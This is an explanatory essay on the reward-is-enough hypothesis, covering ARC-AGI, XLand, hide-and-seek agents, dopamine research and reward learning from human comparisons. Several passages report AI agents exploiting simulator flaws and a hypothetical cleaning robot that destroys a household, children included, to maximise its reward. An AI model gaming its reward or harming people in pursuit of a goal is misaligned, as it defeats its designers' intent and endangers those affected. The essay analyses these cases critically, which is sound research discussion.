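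Contest entries near the top are much more capable, but people built them for the contest. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on version 2 and 75.56% on version 3 on the public leaderboards. It runs a general language model inside software written for these tasks, in which agents test theories about a game's rules and record the results. Frieder credits many separate design and training choices rather than any single component. Some of the intelligence behind such a score belongs to the people who designed the system.

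Early in 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* could still argue that broad knowledge and reasoning about new problems were separate abilities, because language models scored above 90% on many tests of knowledge and below 20% on version 2. That gap has closed, and the results on version 3 are better evidence of generality than the earlier ones, because GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model that worked out the rules and goals of games new to it in fewer actions than people needed. In its notes, it recorded each game's mechanics in a compact algebra it invented as it played.

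ARC Prize still does not call it AGI, because the games are small, their rules are fixed and each has a definite end. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of claims about AGI, was impressed but expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. A score also doesn't measure how many similar games a model played in training, so it leaves open Chollet's question of how much practice the skill took. Version 3 therefore shows that general models can now learn an unfamiliar game quickly, but not that they acquired this ability efficiently.

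### Training on the test

ARC-AGI-3 is a poor reward for an untrained agent for the same reasons that it is a good test. Under the Foundation's limit, random play should solve a level at most once in 10,000 tries, so an untrained agent would almost never earn a reward. The winner of a 2025 preview contest worked around this problem by using reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen, and it scored 12.58%. An agent that can already win some of the time has more to learn from. Frieder's system started from a capable language model, and one submission in each contest used weights further trained by reinforcement learning.

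Training on a test also makes its score less informative. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. The natural remedy is to use new tasks, and Legg and Hutter's formula has an infinite supply. But they saw that an agent could learn patterns in whatever procedure generates the environments, and suggested resetting its memory between them. This works for testing an agent but can't work for training it, because the purpose of training is to make the agent keep what it learns.

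People can write the tasks instead, but this is slow. The Foundation set up a game studio, tested 414 candidate games on 486 people, and kept 135 games. To check that two games were different, its staff looked for a single program that solved both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Models caught up within months, and the Foundation is preparing a fourth version for early 2027, which will test whether AI can invent new ideas.

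## Could one simple reward in a complex world produce every human ability?

The reward-is-enough hypothesis rests on the idea that if an agent's world already contains enough tasks, nobody has to write new ones. Success in a world as rich as ours takes perception, memory, language and social skill. Silver and colleagues therefore reason that an agent that collects as much reward as possible must have these abilities, even if the reward is not defined in terms of them.

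The main example in "Reward Is Enough" is a squirrel whose only reward is not being hungry. To eat well all year, the squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember those places and bluff other squirrels that might steal the nuts. The paper makes the same argument about a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness.

Silver and colleagues then go through abilities that AI researchers usually train separately. Training a program to label photographs normally penalizes every mistake equally, but the harm from mistaking a crocodile for a log depends on whether the animal making the mistake is walking or swimming. An agent that learns to see to earn reward would take that into account. They make a similar argument about language. People choose words to achieve goals, as when a salesperson tries to sell something or a politician tries to win votes, and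 no collection of existing text contains the best words for controlling a disease that has yet to appear.

Silver and colleagues discuss general intelligence last. Legg and Hutter measured it by adding up performance over many environments, but Silver and colleagues think one environment is enough to produce it if that environment is varied. For example, an animal that eats fruit may find a new tree every day, and in some years it will also face an injury, a drought or an invading species.

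### Collecting pebbles

Silver and colleagues also claim that the choice of reward hardly matters. Suppose an agent gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. It can first walk along a beach, but to collect more it must understand tides, store its pebbles and persuade people to help. Later it could use vehicles, quarry rock to make new pebbles, and eventually start a company. An agent rewarded for staying alive or for keeping its battery charged would need many of the same abilities.

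The example works because there is always another pebble to collect, and collecting more keeps getting harder. On a small island with a hundred pebbles, the agent could collect them all in an afternoon and would gain nothing by learning to talk. The choice of reward therefore matters, since at a minimum the agent must be able to keep earning more by becoming more capable.

An agent's surroundings matter even more. AlphaZero had the same win-or-lose reward in chess and Go but learned different skills because the games were different. Silver and colleagues accept that an agent's experiences will shape its abilities, but argue that some form of intelligence should emerge whatever the details, just as children become capable adults in every culture.

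That is a reasonable answer to whether intelligence would appear, but the reward does little to specify it. The rule for rewarding pebble collection fits on one line, while everything that would make a pebble collector learn to negotiate or build a quarry is in the world around it, including the people it negotiates with. A designer who trains the agent in a simulation has to build that world too.

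### Does a maximiser need human abilities?

In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) rejects the claim that a robot maximising cleanliness must have the abilities on Silver and colleagues' list. The robot could instead destroy everything that makes a mess, including utensils, pets, children and their parents. Glukhov concludes that people must give the robot prohibitions in advance, because it can't be left to learn by trial and error that killing is wrong.

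The robot would need perception and planning to destroy a household, so it isn't a counterexample to the claim that a simple reward could produce general intelligence. But the abilities that earn the most reward may differ from the ones people have. A robot that gets rid of the children, for example, doesn't need the social skills to make them tidier.

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, Herbert Roitblat calls the hypothesis circular. Silver and colleagues describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence as maximising reward. Roitblat compares this to a Molière character's explanation that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing property.

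A related complaint is that the hypothesis fits any outcome. A defender can credit the reward if a pebble collector learns to talk, and can answer that its world did not require talking if it never does. Silver and colleagues come close to making such a claim when they write that reward maximisation will produce social intelligence if an environment requires it, which could hardly be false of a perfect maximiser. Roitblat recalls Noam Chomsky's criticism of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained speech by past rewards. Someone looking at a painting might say "Dutch" or "hideous", or suggest lunch, and Skinner would have to assume an earlier reward for each remark that he could not identify.

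Glukhov's own counterexamples run into the same problem. Many criminals would earn more over a lifetime by working legally, and Glukhov takes this as proof that reward does not shape their behaviour. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that income was never their reward. But if the reward can be whatever makes the behaviour optimal, the hypothesis explains crime and honesty equally well and can't predict which one a person will choose.

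An enormous table of stored responses could earn as much reward as an agent that understands its surroundings. Abel and colleagues leave open whether reward can produce the right kinds of cognition as well as the right behaviour. Silver and colleagues can partly answer this because they assume an agent with limited memory in a world too varied for any table it could hold, so the agent has to learn as it goes.

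The objection that the argument is circular is mostly right about perfect reward maximisers. Researchers can still test which abilities help an agent get more reward in a particular world, and whether an agent that starts without those abilities will acquire them.

### From a perfect maximiser to one that learns

The hypothesis in *Reward is enough* concerns an agent that is already good at maximising reward, perhaps using algorithms that nobody has discovered. Silver and colleagues separately conjecture that powerful reinforcement learning agents placed in complex environments will develop general intelligence in practice. They offer no guarantee about how much experience this would take, and they acknowledge that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

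Owning a quarrying company may be the best way to collect pebbles, but an agent that starts with random movements would have to hire workers and buy machinery before it saw any benefit. AlphaStar had the same difficulty with building an air force and needed human games to overcome it. An agent also needs some knowledge from the start. A newborn gazelle cannot learn by trial and error to run from a lion, and Silver and colleagues agree that evolution or a designer must provide such knowledge.

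Roitblat further argues that reward can only select among the behaviours an agent already produces. A mouse dropped into a cave does not learn to fly and navigate by sonar like a bat. AlphaZero's designers had already decided that it would take in a board position and output probabilities for legal moves. It never had to learn that players take turns or that stones may not go in a pile, and a program built this way could not play Monopoly.

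Roitblat is right that these decisions are a large human contribution, and that a general agent would have to work out for itself how to represent a new problem. But Roitblat underrates what an agent can do with the actions it has. AlphaZero's designers supplied the legal moves, and it combined them into openings they had not planned.

Silver and colleagues also consider whether a reward gives an agent too little information to learn from. They answer that the agent can use other signals to help it get more reward. It can learn to predict its future reward, which gives it feedback long before the reward arrives. It can also learn by predicting what it will observe next and by watching other agents. They accept that learning efficiently in a complex world is still an unsolved problem, and invite other researchers to work on it.

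### The bird and the spider

Some of those other signals may be necessary. In his essay *Reward Is Not Enough*, Steven Byrnes, who studies how a brain-like AI might work, argues that a single reward cannot sensibly train every part of such a system.

One of Byrnes's cases is a young bird that must learn to sing. A reward for good singing teaches the bird which notes to produce, but the bird also has to decide whether to practise or look for food. The same reward would make a poor singer give up when practice is most valuable. Rewarding improvement doesn't solve the problem, because a bird that improves slowly should still keep practising. The solution is to send different rewards to different parts of the brain. The part that controls the notes gets more reward for better songs, and the part that chooses activities gets more reward for practising when the songs are worse. Byrnes reports that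 evolution arrived at this arrangement.

The other case is wishful thinking. Suppose a man named Ned is camping, hears scuttling, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. Suppose too that his whole brain learns by one rule, which makes whatever led to the bad experience less likely. Ned sensibly becomes less keen on camping there. He also becomes less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system becomes less likely to recognise a spider. Each change reduces unpleasant experiences, but the last two leave him worse informed. The parts of a brain that work out what is happening should therefore learn from whether they were correct, and only the parts that choose actions should learn from reward.

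The game-playing programs already follow this rule. AlphaGo Zero's value estimate was trained to match the result of each game. If it had been trained only to be high, the program would have predicted a win in every game and had no basis for choosing one move over another.

This is compatible with *Reward is enough* if "enough" means that reward is the only objective the whole system serves, but not if it means that no part of the system needs any other training signal. Byrnes expects the reply that a system with several signals is still reinforcement learning, only a more sophisticated kind. He would accept that, but he did not read the paper that way. Silver and colleagues explicitly allow additional signals, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Byrnes also objects that the paper's animal examples conflate learning within a lifetime with evolution over many generations.

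### Hide-and-seek

Several laboratories have tried simple rewards in simulated worlds. OpenAI's best-known attempt, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), had one to three hiders and one to three seekers play hide-and-seek in a physics simulation with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place.

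At each step, hiders got +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and seekers got the opposite. Agents that strayed too far from the play area lost 10 points. The reward did not depend directly on boxes or ramps. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and no agent received any reward, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

Both teams learned by self-play, and six strategies appeared in turn. The numbers of games are approximate.

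| Strategy | Games played by then | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing | Start | Seekers chased and hiders ran |
| Forts | 25 million | Hiders pushed boxes together and locked them to make a shelter |
| Ramps | 100 million | Seekers used ramps to get over the walls |
| Ramp defence | 110 million | Hiders took the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them |
| Box surfing | 380 million | Seekers climbed from a locked ramp onto a box and rode it to the shelter |
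| Surf defence | Later | Hiders locked all the boxes before building |

The team had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. Box surfing worked because an agent could push itself along without touching the ground, so if it stood on a box and held on, the box moved too. This unplanned behaviour is a good answer to the strong form of Roitblat's objection, since training produced something new from three simple actions. It also relied on a flaw in the simulation, and Baker and colleagues found their agents very good at exploiting such flaws.

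Each new strategy gave the other team a new, harder problem while the reward stayed the same. The strategies also depended on the surroundings, and fewer of them appeared when the rooms and objects varied less from game to game.

For comparison, the team trained agents in the same kind of world with a reward for reaching situations they had rarely been in before. These agents moved boxes a good deal when the reward counted only where the boxes were, but hardly used them when it counted everything the agents could observe, presumably because there were many easier ways to find something new. At least for agents that have to learn, two simple rewards in the same world can lead to very different skills.

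Baker and colleagues next tested whether hide-and-seek had taught the agents more general skills. They gave the trained agents five new tasks with the same kinds of objects, let them practise, and compared them with untrained agents and agents trained with the novelty reward. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking boxes in an unknown order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the novelty-trained agents at keeping count of boxes that had moved out of sight. In the fifth task, they learned to build a shelter around a cylinder a little more slowly than the untrained agents, even though they had built shelters in millions of games.

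The team suspects that the agents learned each skill in a form too closely tied to the original game to reuse. It also doubts that this version of the game allows a seventh strategy.

### XLand and its 700,000 games

DeepMind tried to produce broader skills by varying the goal. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a program generates the landscape, objects and rules of each game. Each goal combines simple conditions, such as "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one". The agent receives a description of its goal, sees the world in first person, and gets a reward of 1 for each step at which the goal is met and 0 otherwise. A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes.

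DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that each agent in the final generation trained in XLand for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, spanning about 700,000 games and 4,000 landscapes. The rule for constructing the reward was always the same, but every goal produced a different reward function. XLand is therefore better evidence for training on many rewards than for Silver and colleagues' claim about a single reward.

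The final agent earned some reward on every held-out test task that a person could have solved, but it needed only one successful step out of 900 to do so. The agent also played capture the flag and hide-and-seek without having trained on either game, though it had trained on related goals such as keeping another player in view.

Some of the agent's behaviour was inventive. In one test, it had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp, which had never happened in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab with a gadget and walked up it. In another test, it had to put a purple cube near both a black cube and a yellow cube while keeping the black and yellow cubes apart. It moved the cubes around for most of a minute and stopped when they happened to form a suitable row. It could not see its reward, so it must have recognised from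 the scene that it had met the goal. DeepMind cautions that such successes often look accidental, although they occur consistently.

The agent failed other tests. It fell into a chasm it should have bridged, perhaps because it could escape from every place in its training worlds. It could build one ramp but not a series of them. It also failed to lead another player to a particular floor, even though that player was following it.

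Another 30 minutes of training on a task helped the agent a great deal. Stooke and colleagues tested this on several hand-designed tasks, comparing the agent with a new one that had only the 30 minutes of training on each task. The scores are averages, given as a share of the highest conceivable score.

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| New agent after 30 minutes | 9% |
| XLand agent without practice | 39% |
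| XLand agent after 30 minutes | 77% |

With this practice, the agent also learned to lead the other player to the right floor. So XLand training carried over to new tasks much better than hide-and-seek training had, but all the tasks came from the same simulated world, with the same controls and the same few kinds of object.

The plain reward did not achieve this on its own. Early in training, an agent that happened to be earning reward risked losing it by moving anything, which discouraged it from acting on the world. For the first two generations, Stooke and colleagues therefore modified the reward so that an agent earned it for meeting its goal, then for undoing it, then for meeting it again. A separate program selected the training tasks, keeping a task only if the agent rarely did very well at it but reliably beat random play, and if random play scored badly. When the team removed these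 aids, agents starting from scratch learned nothing useful, even though XLand could reward the same abilities from the start.

### Learning a new task in minutes

The XLand agent mostly relied on habits it had formed in training, but its successor, AdA, had to learn during the test itself. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) added hidden rules to XLand that AdA had to find by experiment. For instance, two objects might vanish when they came close together and new ones appear in their place.

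AdA tried each task several times, for 10 to 40 seconds each, and kept its memory when the world was reset between attempts. Because an agent could use what it discovered in one attempt to earn reward in the next, training favoured agents that explored first and then used what they found. The network's weights stayed fixed during tests, so any improvement came from what AdA remembered.

The expanded world allowed more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. The single-player version of AdA trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion of them. The team then tested it on 30 new hand-designed tasks and had people play the same ones. AdA improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as the people did, although some players complained of delays in the controls.

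People could solve a task called Spacer Tool, in which the player must use one object to move another, but AdA could not. Such situations hardly ever arose in its training. Showing AdA how a person solved a task sometimes helped, but could not make up for such gaps in training. AdA solved some other tasks that people could not, probably because those tasks required precise control.

AdA did not use the modified reward that its predecessor started with, but it still needed a lot of support. It did far worse without a curriculum that picked tasks at the edge of its ability. It could not adapt with a simple recurrent memory and needed a network that could look back at particular moments. The largest network learned poorly from reward alone, and did well only when it spent its first four billion steps partly imitating a smaller, already trained agent. A larger pool of tasks also improved the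 results, which supports Silver and colleagues' view that a richer world leads to more ability, but people had designed that world, as well as the agent's memory and curriculum.

Abel and colleagues have since argued that the field should treat learning as endless adaptation rather than as the search for a solution to a task. By that standard, AdA is only a partial success. When trained on at most six attempts per task, it stopped improving after about thirteen. When trained on up to 24 attempts with a longer memory, it kept improving for more than half an hour of play, but it still began each new task with no memory of the previous one.

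Both DeepMind agents learned almost everything from reward, in a world built for the purpose. The systems that learned unfamiliar games fastest in 2026 started differently. GPT-6 Astra, which needed fewer actions than most people on ARC-AGI-3, is a language model, so it first learned to predict text written by people. Its results therefore don't show whether reward in a rich enough world could have produced the same ability without that text.

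## Do evolution and the human brain show that reward can produce general intelligence?

People had human-level intelligence long before there was any text to learn from. Because they are the only undisputed case of it, it matters whether a reward produced that intelligence. Two processes could have provided such a reward. Over hundreds of millions of years, evolution favoured animals that left more surviving offspring. Within a lifetime, a brain learns from inborn signals such as hunger, pain, curiosity and the pleasure of other people's approval.

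In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes calls the evolutionary version of Silver and colleagues' claim trivial, since evolution obviously produced perception and language. He thinks the version about learning within a lifetime is worth debating but mostly false for animals.

### Selection for offspring

Evolution can be described as reinforcement learning in which the genome is the policy and the number of offspring is the return. Under that description, evolution shows that reward can produce general intelligence, because selection for reproduction alone produced humans.

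The evolution of human intelligence is weak evidence that selection for offspring is enough to produce it. The same selection also produced grass and tapeworms, so something else made our ancestors evolve differently, such as the bodies they already had and the animals they lived among. One success also doesn't show how likely intelligence was to evolve, because anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it did, whether that happens on every planet with life or on one in a billion.

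An animal also can't learn from how many offspring it has, because that feedback comes too late. A squirrel that learned only from its number of grandchildren would die before getting any useful feedback. Evolution instead gave animals rewards that come soon enough to learn from, such as the taste of a good nut. According to *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the best inborn rewards are not fixed, because an animal's success depends on what other animals do, and they are evolving too.

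### When the best reward differs from the goal

About a decade before *Reward is enough*, one of its authors, Satinder Singh, helped to put this idea into mathematics. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, separate the designer's goal from the inner reward that the agent learns from, and define the best inner reward as

r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

Here h is everything that happens in one life of an agent that learns from inner reward r in a randomly chosen environment. F(h) is that life's score on the designer's goal, which for an animal would be reproductive success. The formula picks the inner reward with the highest average score. Because the goal itself is always one of the candidates, the best inner reward never does worse on average than rewarding the agent for the goal directly.

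It can do much better. In one experiment, a simulated bird lives for 10,000 steps on a small grid with three dead-end corridors, one of which has a worm at the end. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird sees a worm only when it is on the same square, and it plans as if its current view were all it needed to know. The goal is to eat as many worms as possible.

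The inner reward had one part for eating and one for novelty. The novelty part was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Singh and colleagues searched for the best weight for each part.

| Inner reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| The goal itself | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
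| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating usually got stuck, because its model of the world kept predicting food where it had found food before. Random movement worked far better. The best reward gave more for novelty than for food. Repeating an action after a gap of 100 steps earned 0.98, while eating added 0.147. This reward kept the bird searching the corridors systematically, and it ate a worm about every 24 steps.

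The best reward depends on the learner's weaknesses. A bird that remembered which corridors it had just checked would have less need for a novelty reward. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argued that an agent that fully understood the world would do best by wanting only descendants. An agent without that understanding does better if it also values eating and sex.

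In another experiment, Singh and colleagues tried about 54,000 inner rewards for an agent that had to open boxes to get food. The boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward made hunger slightly less unpleasant while a box was opening, so the agent practised opening the boxes while they were empty and was ready when food appeared. Young animals may play for a similar reason.

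These worlds are tiny, but the search still took a lot of computation because testing each candidate reward meant running whole lifetimes. Engineers make the same distinction on a smaller scale, between the reward a robot learns from and the standard they use to judge that reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives the example of a robot hand whose reward combines its distance from an object, contact with it and the object's height. The designer judges that reward by how reliably the trained robot picks things up.

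Real animals also seem to have rewards beyond their immediate needs. Singh and colleagues describe experiments in which hungry rats explored new places instead of eating, and monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Children explore so soon after birth that they have had little time to learn that exploring leads to food. The squirrel in *Reward is enough*, whose only reward is not being hungry, is therefore probably simpler than any real squirrel. This is still consistent with the hypothesis, because hunger and curiosity could add up to one number, as they do for the simulated bird.

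### Dopamine and the prediction of reward

The strongest evidence that brains learn from reward as programs do concerns dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release to signal to others. In temporal-difference learning, the method that updated the corridor estimates earlier, each correction is proportional to an error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V is the predicted return from a situation, so the error is positive when things go better than predicted and negative when they go worse. Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and juice worth 1 follows. Without discounting, the errors are as follows.

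| Situation | Error at the light | Error at juice time |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning, juice arrives | 0 | +1 |
| After learning, juice arrives | +1 | 0 |
| After learning, no juice arrives | +1 | −1 |

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that many dopamine neurons in macaque monkeys follow this pattern. The neurons first fired more when the monkeys received unexpected juice. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal predicted the juice, the neurons fired more at the signal instead, and fired less when the expected juice did not come. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that 55 to 80% of the recorded dopamine neurons behaved this way, and that other laboratories have found similar signals in several species.

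Later experiments showed that the signal can cause learning. A rat that already knows a light predicts food normally learns nothing about a tone that is later added to the light, because the food is no surprise. Psychologists call this blocking. When researchers activated the rats' dopamine neurons, the rats did learn about the new cue.

This evidence does not show that the whole brain maximises a single number. Even in the original recordings, a large minority of the neurons did not show the usual response to reward. Since then, researchers have found dopamine neurons that respond when one reward replaces another of equal value, and others that track movement. *Dopamine error signal to actively cope with lack of expected reward* describes some dopamine neurons in rats that fire more when an expected reward fails to arrive, whereas dopamine neurons usually fire less.

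*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara et al., 2025) reports a dopamine signal in mice that does not seem to depend on reward. The mice heard a burst of mostly high or mostly low tones and had to choose the left or right port to get a reward. In one part of the brain, dopamine rose when a mouse made an unpredictable movement, and the response shrank as the movement became a habit. Making the reward larger or smaller than expected had no significant effect on this response. Artificially boosting the signal made mice more likely to repeat whatever they had just done in response to the sound. Greenstreet and colleagues conclude that the signal stabilises habits that the ordinary reward signal has started. Their model could not learn the task from the reward-independent signal alone.

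Dopamine also appears to help rats learn links between events without a reward (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025, *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*). This fits much older evidence that animals learn about their surroundings while wandering freely and use the knowledge later. Dudhabhate and Costa expect neuroscientists to substantially revise or abandon the standard theory. Some proposals keep the theory but replace its single value with several in parallel. In others, dopamine signals errors in predictions of any kind, which would make it a more general teaching signal than a reward.

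### Inborn drives as a reward function

Dopamine research focuses more on how the brain learns from rewards than on what makes juice rewarding in the first place. Byrnes proposes an explanation of what makes things rewarding in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, a series he revised in January 2026. He divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and initially produces useless outputs, and a Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which does not learn from scratch. The Steering Subsystem contains inborn reflexes and computes the rewards that train the Learning Subsystem.

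On this account, a squirrel and a person have roughly similar learning algorithms but different rewards. The squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, and the person's might reward social status.

The steering part has no access to concepts such as debt or soy sauce, because the learning part acquires them during life and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent them. The steering part has to rely on its own crude detectors. A mouse's brainstem, for example, detects birds as expanding dark shapes overhead and makes the mouse run.

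Byrnes expects general intelligence to need a drive for curiosity, at least early in life, before the learner has discovered that finding things out is useful. Curiosity alone might not be enough, since a purely curious learner could spend forever studying the shapes of clouds. Newborn babies attend to faces and speech, and Byrnes thinks an artificial learner may need a similar drive to pay attention to people. He thinks intelligence doesn't require most other human drives, such as love, guilt and the fear of spiders. If he is right, a fairly short list of rewards could produce general intelligence, given a good enough learning algorithm.

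Nobody has that algorithm, and how much of the brain learns from scratch is also disputed. Byrnes's own estimate is more than 90% in humans. He points out that a region made up largely of tissue that learns from scratch takes up 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees and 22% in frogs. This suggests that flexible behaviour needs a lot of learning tissue, but a region's size does not show how much of its wiring is inborn.

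### What nobody knows about social drives

Few people study the brain's reward function directly. Byrnes complains in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that a 300-page reinforcement learning textbook will devote a few paragraphs to what the reward should be and the rest to how to maximise it. He sees the same neglect among neuroscientists interested in AI. He wants to understand human kindness well enough to write a reward function that would make a machine care about people.

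One difficulty is that people can get a reward just by thinking. In *Reward Function Design*, a companion essay, Byrnes describes someone who realises that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment. The person feels pleasure at that moment, although nothing around them has changed. Most reward functions in AI score only actions and events, so they could not produce this reward. Bowling and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover it either, unless thoughts count as actions, because the theorem applies to histories of what an agent saw and did.

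Byrnes has proposed two reward signals that might explain much of human kindness. Sympathy Reward makes people feel good when they believe a friend is happy and bad when they believe a friend is suffering. Approval Reward makes them feel good or bad depending on how they believe a friend feels about them, and with practice they can get a weaker version by imagining how they would look to somebody they admire. Byrnes traces pride and the wish to follow social norms to Approval Reward.

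The circuit behind these signals is still a hypothesis. The brainstem has no concept of a friend, so Byrnes suggests that it reacts to simple cues such as faces, voices and gentle touch, and that learning extends the reaction to people who are absent. He says testing this will require far more data on how the relevant neurons connect.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, July 2026) describes further unknowns. Some people feel sympathy for flies and others don't, and it isn't clear exactly why. People may also stay honest partly because they might get caught. If so, the same drive would have different effects in someone who could never be caught. Byrnes argues both sides at length. He finds the effects of Approval Reward harder to predict than those of Sympathy Reward, and the effects of both together harder still.

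### The cost of a lifetime and the cost of evolution

How encouraging the human example is for AI depends on whether a designer would have to repeat evolution or only the learning that happens in one lifetime. Suppose a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, a common middle estimate that could be wrong by several powers of ten. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain would perform about 10²⁴ operations by age thirty. Training runs for the largest language models passed that figure around 2022.

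Adding up the activity of all the nervous systems that lived over the course of evolution leading to humans gives a rough estimate of 10⁴¹ or 10⁴² operations. This is at least 10¹⁷ times the computation a human brain does while growing up, and far beyond any existing computer, even without the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. However, evolution wasn't directed at producing intelligence, so a search that was might need much less computation.

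The lifetime figure is the right one only if a designer can supply whatever a newborn brain already has. The genome limits how detailed that can be. It has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes. An adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so the genome cannot list them individually, and most of their detail must come from general rules of growth and from experience. This supports Byrnes's picture to some extent. But 750 megabytes can still hold a lot of useful structure, and even a short set of rules may be very hard to find, which may partly explain evolution's enormous total.

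### What people learn from one another

Byrnes writes that a person can learn to drive in about a week, with a brain that evolved long before cars, while companies have spent 15 years and billions of dollars teaching AI to do it. Readers of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* objected that learners already have years of experience moving around and watching traffic. People have also spent over a century redesigning cars, roads and signs to suit human drivers. One reader added that a new immigrant who speaks neither English nor Welsh can't pass the British theory test, which nobody would blame on the brain's reward function.

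The objection applies to much of what makes human intelligence general. People 100,000 years ago had brains much like ours but no algebra, medicine or writing. People developed these by teaching one another over many generations, so a single brain and its rewards explain only part of what a modern adult can do.

Culture can't be the whole explanation either. Chimpanzees raised in human homes hear a lot of speech but never learn to hold an ordinary conversation. Human children must bring something extra, which could be a better learning algorithm, inborn structure for language, or stronger rewards for attending to people and pleasing them. Existing evidence doesn't distinguish well between these possibilities.

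This also weakens Byrnes's case that social drives are unnecessary for general intelligence. His evidence is that some very capable people lack some of the usual social instincts. But those people grew up talking to and learning from others who had those instincts and had already worked out most of what they taught.

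## How is reward supplied for tasks that have no score?

Answering emails and running a business do not come with a score the way games do. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a major obstacle to using reinforcement learning outside games. For most useful tasks, only the user knows the goal, and they may be unable to put it into words, let alone a formula. The reward must also separate inspired behaviour, such as AlphaGo's 37th move, from cheating, such as exploiting a bug in the simulator, even though both are surprising.

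A suitable reward exists in principle. Leike and colleagues imagine collecting every history in which the agent behaves as the user wants, and rewarding the agent only while its own history belongs to the collection. Nobody could realistically write down this reward, or the reward with perfect memory that Bowling and colleagues constructed. In practice, developers get rewards from people's judgements, automatic checks, AI graders and measurements of the world.

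### Learning a reward from comparisons

Leike and colleagues propose dividing the work between two networks. A reward model uses people's feedback to learn what they want, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns to get a high score from the reward model. This approach assumes that a network can learn what people want accurately enough, much as networks learned to recognise cats without anyone defining a cat. It also assumes that judging a result is often easier than producing it, as with a backflip, which almost anyone can recognise but few can do.

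Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had already tried using the method to teach backflips to Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. It wasn't clear how to write a formula that rewards a good backflip. Hopper learned to maximize the reward that the reward model currently predicted. Meanwhile, a person watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. The reward model kept adjusting its predictions to fit all the choices so far.

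To connect rewards with choices, the team used a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

R_A is the total reward the model predicts for the steps in clip A, and R_B is the total for clip B. Suppose clip A shows most of a flip and gets 2.0, while clip B shows a clumsy hop and gets 0.5. Since exp(2.0) is 7.39 and exp(0.5) is 1.65, the model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 7.39/(7.39 + 1.65), or 82%. Only the gap between the totals matters, so totals of 12 and 10.5 would give the same probability. Elo ratings turn gaps into probabilities the same way, and a reward gap of 1.5 corresponds to a lead of about 260 Elo points.

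Training reduces a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. The penalty is 0.20 if the person picks A and 1.70 if the person picks B. In the second case, training raises the total for B and lowers it for A.

People sometimes pick the wrong clip by accident. Under the plain formula, a mistake on a pair whose predicted rewards differ by 10 would bring a penalty of 10, and a few such mistakes could badly distort the reward model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of either choice then never falls below 5%, which limits the penalty to about 3.

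After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do repeated backflips and land upright each time. The researchers made the comparisons themselves and judged the result by eye because there was no score to check it against.

For tasks that have a score, the team hid it from the agent and used it only to evaluate the result. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons per task worked nearly as well as training on the true score. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons each. The agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of the game are hard to judge. In Enduro, a driving game, it did better than an agent trained on the real score with the same algorithm. An agent that moves at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so it can learn little from the score, but people gave it credit for getting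 closer.

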